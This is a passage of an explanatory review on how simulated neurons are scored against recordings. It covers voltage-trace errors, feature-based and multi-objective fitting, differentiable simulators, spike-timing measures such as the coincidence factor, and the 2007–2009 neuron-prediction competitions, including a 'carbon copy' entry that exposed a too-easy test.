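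This problem is worse with real neurons because their responses vary from one repeat to the next. If the spike falls at random in one of ten neighbouring 1-millisecond slots, the prediction with the lowest error is the average of the recordings, a bump 10 millivolts high and 10 milliseconds long. Its error is about 9.5 millivolts on every repeat, but it doesn't resemble anything a neuron produces. The usual workaround is to pick one repeat and fit it point by point. Druckmann, Banitt and colleagues (2007) object in *A Novel Multiple Objective Optimization Framework for Constraining Conductance-Based Neuron Models* that the choice of repeat is partly arbitrary and that the variation between repeats may itself matter to how the brain works.

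Many papers report a relative error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the recorded trace. Neurons rest at around −70 millivolts, so the resting voltage makes up most of the divisor. In the example, the missing spike gives a relative error of about 14% and the late spike about 20%. A model with perfectly timed spikes that sits 10 millivolts too high throughout also scores about 14%, so a reader can't tell from the percentage alone whether a model never fires or has a slightly wrong baseline.

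### Leaving out time

One remedy is to ignore when things happen. *Neurofitter* (2007) describes a program that plots the voltage at each moment against its rate of change. This is called a phase-plane plot. A resting neuron stays near one point on it, and each spike traces a loop whose shape depends on how fast the voltage rises and falls. The program lays a grid over the plot and counts how many samples fall into each box. If $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of recorded samples in box $(i,j)$ and $q_{ij}$ the fraction of model samples, the error is the root-mean-square difference between the two grids:

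$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_x N_y}\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij} - q_{ij})^2},$$

where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of columns and rows. The late spike now scores zero, because it traces the same loop as the recorded one, and the flat line scores worse because it has no loop. How often the neuron fires still counts, since more spikes put more samples on the loop.

If the grid's boxes are too small, two nearly identical traces share none of them, and if they are too large, all traces look alike. The program's developers typically used between 100 and 500 boxes along each side. Resting voltage dominates the count. In the example, 99% of the samples are at rest, so a model with a perfect spike whose resting voltage falls in the neighbouring box has a mismatch of 0.99 in two boxes. A model with no spike has a mismatch of only 0.01 in two boxes. An error of a few millivolts at rest can therefore add 99 times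 as much to the mismatch as a missing spike.

The developers had this problem when they fitted a model of a bursting neuron, which fires in rapid groups of spikes. Their search kept settling on a wrong solution. With an alternative formula that gave small mismatches more influence, the search found almost exactly the right solution within 1,000 trial runs, though that formula is also more sensitive to noise.

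The phase plane doesn't show the order of events. A neuron that first fires steadily and then in bursts gets nearly the same plot as one that does the reverse. The program can divide a trace into time ranges and score each separately. For a detailed model of a Purkinje cell (a large neuron of the cerebellum), the developers used 42 such fragments from different recording sites and currents. This restores some of the timing, but the modeller has to decide how much.

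### Scoring features

An experienced researcher who compares two traces by eye looks at how many spikes there are, how soon the first one comes and how wide they are. Druckmann and colleagues turned this habit into a score. For each feature they take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of repeated recordings, and express the model's value $f$ as a distance from the mean in units of that spread:

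$$z = \frac{|f - \mu|}{\sigma}.$$

If a cell fires 20 spikes on average with a standard deviation of 2, a model that fires 23 is 1.5 standard deviations off. Measuring errors in standard deviations puts millivolts, milliseconds and spike counts on a common scale, and it penalizes the model only slightly for differences that the cell shows from one repeat to the next. The late spike in the earlier example has the right count, height and width. If the timing of the cell's first spike varies by 2 milliseconds, the delay adds an error of one standard deviation, while the flat line has the wrong spike count.

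A feature score covers only the features on its list, so two traces can agree on spike count, width and time to first spike but differ in how the later spikes are spaced or in the voltage between them. Erratic cells are also easier to match than reliable ones, because errors are measured in units of $\sigma$, which is larger for erratic cells.

The threshold for accepting a model also varies widely. Druckmann, Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Effective Stimuli for Constructing Reliable Neuron Models*, recorded 15 repeats of each stimulus and accepted a model only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the mean. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a large model of cortical tissue, accepted neuron models up to five standard deviations from the experimental mean. If a feature follows a normal distribution, about one recording in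 20 falls outside two standard deviations and fewer than one in a million falls outside five, so "within the experimental range" is a much weaker claim under the second threshold. A modeller who has to fill a large network with neurons, many of them never recorded, has reason to be lenient.

The scores can be tested without a model. Ambros-Ingerson, Grover and Holmes (2007), in *Comparison of match functions applied to records with trains of action potentials*, reasoned that two recordings from the same cell should score as more alike than recordings from different cells. They injected the same half-second current pulse into hippocampal pyramidal cells and tested several scores on the recordings. A score that aligned the two traces at their spikes before comparing them did better than scores based on spike times or on the phase plane. Aligning spikes is easy when each trace has one, but when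 one trace has 9 and the other has 12, someone has to decide which spikes correspond. *Neurofitter* gives this as a reason for avoiding the method.

### Several scores at once

When traces are compared on several features, each feature has its own error, and the simplest way to combine the errors is a weighted sum. *A flexible, interactive software tool for fitting the parameters of neuronal models* (Friedrich, Vella and colleagues, 2014) presents software with eleven error measures that users can mix in any proportion. One is the ordinary squared error with a window around each spike cut out, which leaves the voltage between spikes, where squared error works. *Evaluation and comparison of methods for neuronal parameter optimization* includes a test problem that fits a ten-parameter model to a real hippocampal neuron, giving equal weight to this measure, the spike count and the time to first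 spike. Equal weights are still a choice, because the biology doesn't determine how much a missing spike should count relative to a late one.

Multi-objective search postpones that choice. It keeps the errors separate and compares models by domination: one model dominates another if it is better on at least one error and no worse on any of the rest. Suppose three models have these errors, in standard deviations:

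| Model | Error in firing rate | Error in spike width |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The search drops C because A and B both dominate it, and keeps A and B because neither dominates the other. A weighted sum would have picked B with equal weights, or A if the firing rate had been weighted three times as heavily.

Druckmann and colleagues used this comparison in a genetic algorithm, a search that starts with many random models, keeps the better ones, and mixes and slightly alters their parameters to produce the next generation. They fitted two kinds of inhibitory neuron from the cortex, one that fires fast and steadily and one whose firing slows under a constant current. They obtained a varied set of models for each kind and proposed using these models as building blocks for large networks, since real neurons of the same kind also vary.

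Domination ignores the size of the differences between models. A model that is slightly better than all the others on one feature survives even if it does very badly on every other feature, and this becomes easier as the number of features grows. The final models therefore still need to meet a pass mark, such as the two-standard-deviation rule.

### Giving spikes more weight

Another approach keeps the point-by-point comparison but makes errors during spikes count for more. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, used it to train a neural network that imitates detailed neuron models. They add a second term to the relative error and multiply it by ten. In that term, each squared error carries a weight that depends on the recorded voltage $y_i$, here in millivolts:

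$$g(y_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_i + 20)/50}}.$$

The weight is about 0.27 at a resting voltage of −70 millivolts and about 0.73 at a spike's peak of +30 millivolts. On the fast-firing cells, this weighting reduced the error in spike height to 8.7%, from 15.7% with the best alternative the team trained at full scale. The error in the spacing of spikes fell from 29% to 17%, and accuracy between spikes did not decrease.

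Even with the weighting, the late spike in the example scores 17% worse than the flat line, compared with 41% worse under the ordinary error. No weighting of this kind can reverse the order, because the error for a late spike is the error for a missing spike plus the error for a false one. The weighting helps because spikes take up so little of a trace that the network could otherwise fail to learn them. It works best when the model can already place its spikes at nearly the right time.

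### Known models and real cells

Developers often test a fitting procedure on surrogate data. They generate traces from a model with known parameters and check whether the procedure recovers those parameters. *Neurofitter* used surrogate data in both its demonstrations because a good solution was then known to exist, so any failure had to come from the error measure or the search.

Druckmann's group found that testing a fitting procedure on surrogate data can mislead. Some procedures that fitted surrogate data very well gave unbalanced results on recordings from real cells. With surrogate data, the search space contains a perfect solution, and the procedure only has to find it. A real neuron has channels and branches that the model lacks, so there may be no perfect solution. The procedure then has to rank imperfect models, and a test on surrogate data doesn't show whether it ranks them sensibly.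 Scores based on extracted features were better at picking good approximations.

Root-mean-square error can pass a surrogate test because, like any reasonable score, it gives a perfect model a score of zero. But if every available model that fires a spike does so a little early or late, the model that doesn't fire gets the lowest error. Two scores can both identify a perfect model yet rank imperfect ones differently, which matters for real neurons because only imperfect models of them are available.

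A more demanding test uses held-out recordings from real cells. In a 2011 study, Druckmann and colleagues fitted models of cortical neurons to responses to some kinds of current and tested them on others. Models fitted to constant steps predicted responses to ramps (steadily rising currents) with an average error of 1.3 standard deviations, while models fitted to ramps predicted responses to steps with an average error of 2.4. Models fitted to a fluctuating current reproduced the spike times in that recording perfectly, and those for a second fluctuating current almost perfectly. But they missed the features of step responses by 2.6 standard deviations, an error that tests on fluctuating currents alone would not have revealed. The best training set was a mixture of steps and ramps. Models fitted to it predicted responses to the two fluctuating currents with coincidence factors (a score for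 spike timing, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.91 and 0.92.

This is surprising because fluctuating currents are more like what a neuron receives in the brain. The result means that the quality of a fit depends on the choice of stimulus as well as on the score. In *Automatic Construction of Predictive Neuron Models*, Nogaret, Meliza and colleagues (2016) fitted models with nine types of ion channel to neurons from the zebra finch's song system. They then tested each model on a wider range of stimuli, comparing it with the cell's voltage under 20 to 50 different current patterns.

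### Differentiable simulators

Genetic algorithms only compare the scores of different parameter sets, so they become very slow when there are many parameters. A differentiable simulator also computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if each parameter changed slightly. The fitting program can then adjust all the parameters at once to improve the score, which is also how engineers train neural networks. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) built *Jaxley*, a differentiable simulator for detailed neuron models. For a network with 3.2 million adjustable parameters, it computed the gradient in 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation would have taken more than two years.

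Fitting with gradients requires a score that varies smoothly with the parameters, which rules out some of the best features, such as spike count. If a small parameter change leaves the count at 12, the gradient is zero and gives no direction, and at the point where the count jumps to 13, the gradient is undefined. Deistler and colleagues therefore used the mean and standard deviation of the voltage in two time windows when they fitted a 19-parameter neuron to a simulated recording. The search typically found a good match in nine steps and needed almost ten times fewer simulations than a genetic algorithm.

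Simulated traces were compared with recordings from four real cells using dynamic time warping, a score that locally stretches or compresses time to line up two traces before measuring the difference. This reduces the penalty for a late spike, but it also makes the score less informative about timing. A first attempt with few runs got the firing rate roughly right but did not reproduce how the cells' firing slowed under constant current. After 1,000 parallel runs, the fits closely resembled the recordings, but a genetic algorithm using similar hardware produced fits of about the same quality.

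Gradient descent did better than the genetic algorithm once models were larger. In a test with 1,390 parameters, gradient descent reached a low error within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times higher after 500. The test used simulated data, with the voltage known in every branch of the neuron, yet some parameters were still poorly determined. Experimenters would need voltage imaging to get comparable data from a real cell.

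In *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator without recording from inside any cell. They placed pieces of macaque retina on a grid of 512 electrodes and fitted models to the average voltage pattern that each neuron's spike produced across the grid. Comparing these patterns point by point was unreliable because small shifts in time caused large errors. The team instead compared smooth versions of features such as the height of each peak, the duration of the spike and its travel time between electrodes. In simulated tests, this recovered the true parameters much better than the squared error did. With a few minutes of real recordings, the models predicted whether neurons would fire in response to new combinations of stimulating electrodes with 90.6% accuracy. This tested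 the models on held-out data from real cells, but did not test how well they matched the shape of a neuron's voltage trace.

### Models with learned parts

If a real neuron contains a channel that the model lacks, no adjustment of the existing parameters will fully make up for it. Hybrid models fill the gap with a small neural network. In the equation for the voltage $V$ of a cell with capacitance $C$, they keep the currents that are understood and learn the rest:

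$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I_{\text{known}} + I_{\text{learned}}.$$

Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, removed the potassium channel from a simulated neuron and had a network learn the channel's behaviour from a single voltage trace. The network could output only how far and how quickly the channel opens at each voltage, two curves that experimenters can also measure.

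During training, the search tended to settle on models that did not spike. To counter this, the team added a term to the score that compares the rate of change of the simulated and recorded voltages, and so the total current. This term guides the search even when the spikes don't line up. They also trained in stages, starting with the resting part of the trace, then adding one spike, then a second, and finally the entire spike train.

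In 17 of 20 runs the final root-mean-square error was below 2 millivolts, which requires almost exact spike timing. The other three runs had errors large enough to raise the average over all 20 to 7.9 millivolts. The successful model also predicted responses to currents between 9 and 21 picoamperes, although it had been trained only at 15. But all the data were simulated, so the finding of Druckmann's group applies here. The model had exactly the right structure except for the missing channel, which is never the case for a model of a real cell.

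The same paper replaces a neuron's dendrites with a learned current. The reduced model runs up to ten times faster than the full model, which has 154 compartments, and its voltage at the cell body stays close to that of the full model. But the learned variables do not correspond to anything in particular in the dendrites, so this part of the model is a simulation even if the rest is an emulation.

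### How close models of human neurons come

Recent work by Ghafourpour and colleagues shows how well detailed models match 37 inhibitory neurons from the human temporal cortex. The neurons are of three types, named after the molecules that mark them: parvalbumin (PVALB), somatostatin (SST) and vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP). An evolutionary search had produced up to 60 detailed models of each neuron, with the cell's real branching shape and ion channels throughout. The team then trained one neural network per cell type to imitate these models. A network produces 10,000 traces in about 10 seconds, while the detailed models take about ten hours on the same workstation.

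The table gives relative errors for the voltage trace and for the number of spikes. Its last two columns show how much the recordings differ from one another.

| Cell type and measure | Fast network vs detailed model | Detailed model vs recording | Repeats in the same cell | Different cells of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVALB, voltage | 1.7% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| SST, voltage | 1.9% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
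| VIP, voltage | 2.7% | 24.5% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| PVALB, spike count | 19.3% | 42.5% | 46.6% | 108.5% |
| SST, spike count | 12.0% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 117.4% |
| VIP, spike count | 18.0% | 49.5% | 10.6% | 91.7% |

The fast network is much closer to the detailed models than those models are to real neurons, so matching the models more accurately would do little to bring the network closer to the neurons. Ghafourpour and colleagues suggest that improving the detailed models, or training directly on recordings, may matter as much as making the network more accurate.

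Repeat recordings from the same cell serve as a rough ceiling, and recordings from other cells of the same type serve as a baseline. On voltage, the detailed models do worse than the baseline, since a model differs from its neuron more than another neuron of the same type does. On spike count, they easily beat the baseline, and for PVALB and SST cells they are about as close to the recording as a second recording would be. The gap between the two results is probably due partly to errors in the models' resting voltage. The models' error in average voltage after the current stops is 14% to 25%, almost the same as their error over the entire trace. At −70 millivolts, 14% is about 10 millivolts, which would produce most of the voltage error even if every spike were in the right place.

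For all these comparisons, the team had only one or two recordings per cell to set against its dozens of models. That is too few to tell whether the models vary in the way the cell does, and it also makes the figures for repeats uncertain. Every test used a constant current, so the results do not show how the models would respond to the irregular input that neurons receive in a brain.

The paper also contains a real example of a trace without spikes getting the lower voltage error. When the team withheld the information identifying which neuron to imitate, the network stopped producing spikes altogether. Its voltage error was 8%, compared with 13% between the detailed PVALB models and the recordings.

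Voltage error was equally misleading for new cases. For new parameter settings of PVALB cells the network had been trained on, it rose to 13.7%, largely because one displaced spike shifts all the later ones, but the error in spike spacing was under 4%. For two PVALB cells the network had not been trained on, the voltage error was only 7.9%, but the errors in spike spacing and spike count were 75% and 53%. The network was given six electrical features of each new cell, which were not enough to predict its firing. A fast model of a particular neuron therefore still depends on a detailed model of that neuron, which in turn depends on recordings from it.

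## How is the timing of simulated spikes scored?

A neuron's targets receive its spikes rather than its voltage trace, and because spikes vary little in size, their timing carries most of the information. Many scores therefore use only the spike train, the list of firing times. Researchers extract these times from the recording, for instance by noting each moment at which the voltage rises through 0 millivolts. These scores penalize a spike that comes 2 milliseconds late little or not at all, whereas a point-by-point comparison of traces penalizes it more than a missing spike. The modeller still has to decide how long a delay to tolerate, which depends on how precisely the real neuron times its spikes.

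### Why repeats of the same input differ

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured how precisely neurons in slices of rat cortex repeat their spike times. They blocked the synapses with drugs, so that the only input was the current from their electrode, and injected the same current up to 25 times. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed between repeats, but the standard deviation of their timing grew from 0.62 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last. When they added the same random fluctuations to each repeat, resembling the combined effect of many synapses, the spikes came at nearly the same times throughout. In the best recordings from each of ten cells, almost all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of under a millisecond.

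A constant current is the same at every moment, so each spike's timing depends on when the previous one occurred, and timing errors accumulate. If the intervals between spikes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 9 milliseconds, the timing error after 12 intervals has a standard deviation of $9\sqrt{12} \approx 31$ milliseconds.

Fluctuations help because a sudden rise in current carries the voltage quickly through the threshold. Noise that shifts the voltage by $\delta V$ shifts the crossing by roughly

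$$\delta t \approx \frac{\delta V}{dV/dt}.$$

With noise of 0.5 millivolts, a voltage that climbs at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond crosses the threshold up to 5 milliseconds early or late. At 1 millivolt per millisecond, the error is at most 0.5 milliseconds. The next sudden rise comes at the same time on every repeat, so an earlier error usually does not carry over. When Mainen and Sejnowski averaged the current that preceded each spike, they found a brief rise about as large as ten small synaptic inputs arriving within 10 milliseconds. Slower fluctuations gave less precise spikes. Even with fast fluctuations, a spike was occasionally missing or shifted by tens of milliseconds, which disrupted several of the spikes that followed.

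The experiment isolates the last step in a neuron's response, the conversion of current into spikes. Synapses are unreliable, so spike timing in a living brain may be much less repeatable. But based on this result, a fair test of a single-cell model would require it to reproduce individual spikes under a fluctuating current, since it can only be expected to match the firing rate under a constant one.

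### The coincidence factor

The commonest score in this work is the coincidence factor, Γ. It counts how many simulated spikes fall within a short window around a recorded spike, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the average number of spikes in the two trains:

$$\Gamma = \frac{N_{\text{coinc}} - 2f\Delta N_{\text{data}}}{\tfrac12\,(N_{\text{data}} + N_{\text{model}})} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 2f\Delta}.$$

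Here $N_{\text{data}}$ and $N_{\text{model}}$ are the numbers of recorded and simulated spikes, $f$ is the model's firing rate, and the window extends $\Delta$ to either side of a recorded spike. Each simulated spike can match only one recorded spike. A model firing at random would place $2f\Delta$ spikes in each window on average, which gives the chance term. The last factor rescales the score so that a perfect match scores 1.

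Suppose a recording of 10 seconds contains 50 spikes, the model also fires 50, and 40 of them coincide within 4 milliseconds either way. The model's rate is 5 spikes a second, so chance accounts for $2 \times 5 \times 0.004 \times 50 = 2$ coincidences. Then

$$\Gamma = \frac{40 - 2}{50} \times \frac{1}{0.96} \approx 0.79.$$

Whether a Γ of 0.79 is good depends on the cell. Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, describe the usual correction, which is to compute Γ between pairs of repeats from the same neuron and treat the average as a ceiling on the model's score. If that average is 0.85, the model's scaled score is $0.79/0.85 \approx 0.93$. They interpret this ratio as the fraction of predictable spikes that the model predicts.

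A plain count of hits favors models that fire too much. Γ corrects for this by subtracting the hits expected by chance and penalizing every surplus spike. *A benchmark test for a quantitative assessment of simple neuron models* (Jolivet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with 795 recorded spikes. One model hit 763 of them and had a Γ of 0.571, while another hit only 729 but had a Γ of 0.597.

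For cortical cells, Γ stays roughly constant for window widths between about 2 and 12 milliseconds. If the window is much narrower, ordinary jitter prevents spikes from matching. If it is much wider, a random spike train does nearly as well as a good model.

### Where Γ misleads

Γ penalizes extra spikes less than the same number of missing ones. With the same 50 recorded spikes, a model that fires all 50 correctly and adds 25 false ones scores 0.80, while a model that fires only 25, all correct, scores 0.65. Jolivet and colleagues advise checking the firing rate separately, because a model can score a high Γ even when its rate is well above the cell's.

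Γ is also not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it can be negative and swapping the two spike trains can change it (Zeldenrust, Gutkin and Denéve, 2021, *Efficient and robust coding in heterogeneous recurrent networks*). Houghton and Victor (2010), in *Measuring representational distances*, describe a further problem with counting coincidences in a window. With a 4-millisecond window, spikes at 0 and 3 milliseconds match, as do spikes at 3 and 6, but spikes at 0 and 6 do not. Two models can therefore both agree perfectly with a recording and disagree with each other. This matters little when all models are scored against the same recording, but it makes Γ a poor tool for sorting spike trains into groups.

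The scaled score also favours models that leave out the cell's own variability, which is a more serious problem for emulation. Suppose a cell can fire at 100 moments and fires at each with probability 0.8, independently on every repeat. Two repeats have about 80 spikes each and share about 64, so Γ between them is 0.8 if chance coincidences are ignored. A model with the same random omissions also scores 0.8, or 100% after scaling. A model that fires at all 100 moments on every repeat fires 25% too often and never varies, but it shares about 80 spikes with each recording and scores $80/90 \approx 0.89$, or 111% after scaling.

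A model without noise can match a recorded repeat better than another noisy repeat does, which is why the noise ceiling includes a square root. The similarity between two repeats is therefore not a true upper limit on such a model's score, though Naud and Gerstner call this advantage slight. One way to avoid the problem is to average the repeats, which gives the cell's firing rate over time, and compare that curve with the same curve from many runs of the model. But with only a handful of repeats, the averaged curve is unreliable and the comparison is biased. *Improved Similarity Measures for Small Sets of Spike Trains* derives formulas for this bias.

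### Distances between spike trains

Under Γ, a spike that is 3.9 milliseconds late gets full credit and one that is 4.1 milliseconds late gets none. In two other measures, the penalty grows gradually with the timing error. Victor and Purpura's measure, described mathematically in *Metric-space analysis of spike trains* (1998), is based on the edits needed to turn one spike train into the other. Deleting or inserting a spike adds 1 to the total, and moving it by $\delta t$ adds $q|\delta t|$. The distance between the trains is the smallest possible total.

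Suppose the recorded spikes come at 10, 50 and 90 milliseconds and the simulated ones at 12, 50, 97 and 130. With $q = 0.2$ per millisecond, moving one spike by 2 milliseconds adds 0.4 to the distance, moving another by 7 adds 1.4, and deleting the last adds 1, for a total of 2.8. With $q = 0$, moving spikes adds nothing, so only the extra spike counts and the distance is 1. With $q = 2$, moving a spike even 2 milliseconds would add 4, while deleting and reinserting it adds 2, so both mistimed spikes are replaced and the distance rises to 5. In general, no spike moves further than $2/q$, because beyond that point deleting and reinserting it adds less.

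Finding the cheapest edit sounds laborious, but a program can build it up step by step, much as software for comparing genes does. If $G_{i,j}$ is the distance between the first $i$ spikes of one train, at times $u_i$, and the first $j$ of the other, at times $v_j$, then

$$G_{i,j} = \min\{\,G_{i-1,j-1} + q|u_i - v_j|,\;\; G_{i-1,j} + 1,\;\; G_{i,j-1} + 1\,\}.$$

The three options are to match the last two spikes, to delete one, or to insert one.

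Van Rossum (2001), in *A Novel Spike Distance*, avoids matching spikes altogether. He replaces each spike with a pulse that jumps to 1 and then decays exponentially with time constant $\tau$, rather like the effect of a spike on the next neuron. The two trains become two curves, $f$ and $g$, and the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\infty \left[f(t) - g(t)\right]^2 dt.$$

An isolated extra spike adds ½, and an isolated spike that is off by $\delta t$ adds $1 - e^{-|\delta t|/\tau}$. With $\tau = 10$ milliseconds, a spike 2 milliseconds late adds 0.18, and one 7 milliseconds late adds 0.50, about as much as a missing spike. When $\tau$ is very short, the measure is half the number of spikes that have no exact match in the other train. When $\tau$ is very long, it depends only on the two trains' spike counts, $M$ and $N$, and equals $(M-N)^2/2$. Eight extra spikes in an otherwise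 perfect train then add 32, compared with 4 when $\tau$ is short.

According to Houghton and Victor, the two distances often lead to very similar groupings of spike trains. The editing distance is better for finding out what a model gets wrong, because it separates late spikes from missing or extra ones. Van Rossum's distance is easier to compute and changes smoothly as a spike moves, which helps a fitting program. For trains with similar rates, van Rossum recommends a $\tau$ somewhat longer than the cell's membrane time constant.

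Lynch and Houghton (2015), in *Parameter estimation of neuron models using in-vitro and in-vivo electrophysiological data*, fitted models with van Rossum's distance and changed $\tau$ during the search. They started $\tau$ at half the length of the simulation and reduced it towards the average interval between spikes, so the search could match the number of spikes before their exact times. On surrogate data, this worked better than either a long or a short fixed $\tau$.

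Satuvuori and Kreuz (2017), in *Which spike train distance is most suitable for distinguishing rate and temporal coding?*, showed that differences in firing rate still affect both distances when $q$ and $\tau$ are set to measure precise timing. Researchers often treat these parameters as a scale from firing rate to precise timing, but if one train has 60 spikes and the other 50, the editing distance is at least 10 whatever the value of $q$. Satuvuori and Kreuz compared both distances with three newer ones that need no time scale, because they are calculated at each moment from the spikes just before and after it. The table gives their recommendations for those five distances, with Γ added.

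| Measure | Time scale to set | Suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | Window $\Delta$ | Ranking models against repeats from one cell | All-or-nothing window |
| Victor-Purpura | $q$ | Differences in rate, and trains with very few spikes | Timing is usable only if the rates are nearly equal |
| van Rossum | $\tau$ | Trains with very few spikes, and acceptable for rate | Timing is usable only if the rates are nearly equal |
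| ISI-distance and SPIKE-distance | None | Local similarity in rate and timing together | Artefacts with four or fewer spikes in total |
| RI-SPIKE-distance | None | Timing alone | Ignores rate, and has the same artefacts |

A measure that mixes firing rate and spike timing is acceptable for scoring an emulation, because a wrong rate is also an error. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the timing is poor, since a wrong rate can also produce one.

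### The competitions of 2007 to 2009

For years every group tested its model on its own recordings and used its own score. To make results comparable, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland ran a public competition in 2007 and 2008, and an international body for neuroinformatics took it over in 2009. Entrants received the injected currents and the cell's responses to part of them, and had to predict the spike times for the rest. The organizers ranked entries by Γ, scaled by the cell's reliability.

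The input became more realistic each year. In 2007 it was a randomly fluctuating current. In 2008 the experimenters imitated the opening and closing of synaptic channels, and the best scaled score was 91%. In 2009 they simulated six populations of input neurons whose rates changed every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The main challenge that year used 13 recordings of a pyramidal cell's response to a 60-second current and tested models on the last 22 seconds.

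The model of Kobayashi, Tsubo and Shinomoto (2009), in *Made-to-order spiking neuron model equipped with a multi-timescale adaptive threshold*, won the main challenge. Its voltage $u$ simply follows the input current and leaks away, as in the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The difference is in the threshold, which jumps after every spike and then sinks back:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_\infty + \sum_{t_k < t}\;\sum_{j=1}^{3} \alpha_j\, e^{-(t - t_k)/\tau_j}.$$

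Here $t_k$ are the times of the model's earlier spikes and $\theta_\infty$ is the resting threshold. According to Naud and Gerstner, the winner estimated the membrane's time constant from the recorded voltage and fixed the three decay times $\tau_j$ at 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. Only the three jump sizes $\alpha_j$ remained to be fitted, and an exhaustive search found the values with the highest Γ.

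This model predicted 76% of the predictable spikes, while a plain leaky integrate-and-fire model predicted at most 38% on the same task. (A later passage of the same chapter gives 71.6% for 2009 without explaining the difference.) The improvement comes from adaptation. Most cortical pyramidal cells fire less readily after a recent spike, but in the plain model a spike has no further effect once the voltage has reset. Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from the earlier rounds in *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (2008), where they found that the best entries added one more variable to the integrate-and-fire model, for adaptation, recovery after a spike or a moving threshold.

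Detailed models with realistic branches and ion channels did no better. Few people entered one, perhaps because they are hard to fit. The strongest arrived after the deadline and would have ranked third. The winner had the fewest free parameters of any entry, while the detailed models had close to a hundred parameters in total. *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation can be described by an adaptive threshold model* relates the moving threshold to slow potassium currents in real cells, so the threshold is not entirely arbitrary, although the model does not represent the channels themselves.

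Fast-firing inhibitory neurons were easier to predict, with scaled scores of around 100% in 2009. Naud and Gerstner report that other inhibitory neurons, and pyramidal cells nearer the surface of the cortex, were about as predictable as the pyramidal cells of the main challenge. In a separate challenge with current injected both at the cell body and high up in the dendrites, a model reached 84%. These scores all measure how well a model predicts a cell's spikes from injected current. They don't measure whether the model can handle the thousands of synapses through which a neuron normally receives its input.

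### The carbon-copy entry

A group at Kyoto University entered the 2007 round without a neuron model. They had noticed that the cell fired many of its spikes at the same times under different training currents. For each test current, they used their own similarity rule to pick a training current with a suitable mean and variance. They then submitted the spike times recorded under that training current as their prediction. Jolivet and colleagues call this the carbon-copy method.

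It worked because the experimenters generated every current from the same sequence of random numbers, changing only the mean and the size of the fluctuations. Each test current was therefore a shifted and scaled version of the training currents, with sudden rises at the same times. Sudden rises determine when the cell spikes, so it fired at many of the same moments.

The table gives the scaled scores, with a window of 2 milliseconds either way. The organisers added the last two models for reference after the competition.

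| Entry | All four test currents | The three reliable currents |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with moving threshold (winner) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Carbon copy | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Anonymous deterministic model | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Anonymous stochastic model | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Spike response model (organisers) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model (organisers) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

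On the three currents to which the cell responded reliably, the carbon copy scored as well as the best models and clearly better than the winner. The winner led overall because of the fourth current. The averages imply that it scored about 0.69 there and the carbon copy about 0.12. These scores had been divided by the agreement between the cell's own repeats, which was only 0.22 on that current. Before the division, the two values were roughly 0.15 and 0.03, so scaling made a small difference decisive. Jolivet and colleagues expected models to get only the firing rate right on this current.

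The organisers concluded that a neuron tends to produce similar spike sequences whenever its inputs have a similar time course, even if the inputs' means and variances differ a lot. This is a fair conclusion and agrees with the recordings of Mainen and Sejnowski, but it is also an admission that the test was too easy. The organisers planned to use different random sequences in future.

The chance level in Γ could not reveal the problem because it is calculated for a model that fires at random. A stricter baseline is the best score obtainable by copying from the training data. If the carbon copy is the baseline for the three reliable currents, every other entry has a normalized score of zero or less. The models may still have been good. A spike response model computes its spikes from the current and can in principle handle a new sequence, while pasted spikes would match one only by chance.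 The 2007 test could not distinguish such a model from copying, but a single test current made from fresh random numbers would have done so.

### Later use of the competition data

Researchers still use the 2009 recordings, but their scores are hard to compare because only the first 38 seconds are online and each group chooses its own split into fitting and test data. In *Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, AbdelAty, Fouda and Eltawil (2022) fitted two simple models to 10.5 seconds and tested them on the next 10. With one set of parameters for all 13 recordings, their best search algorithm reached an unscaled Γ of 0.51 on the fitting data and 0.40 on the test data. When the same algorithm could choose separate parameters for each recording, it matched the noise of individual repeats, so the fitting score rose to 0.58 and the test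 score fell to 0.35.

In their review of earlier work, AbdelAty and colleagues include a result that looks much better. Yamauchi and colleagues extended the winning model of 2009 so that its threshold also responds to voltage, and reported a Γ of 0.84, against 0.77 for the original. They fitted the extended model to ten of the 13 recordings and tested it on the other three. All 13 are responses to the same current, so the model was not tested on a new input. Spike times copied from one of the ten would have matched the other three about as well as the cell's responses match each other.

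## How well can models predict the activity of small brains and circuits?

When an experimenter injects a current into a single neuron, the modeller knows the neuron's input exactly. In a living brain, each neuron receives input from many others, and nobody can record all of them at the speed of spikes. The largest recordings use calcium imaging, which is usually too slow for spike-timing scores. Researchers therefore compare predicted and recorded activity levels, using a correlation or an average error.

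### Correlation corrected for noise

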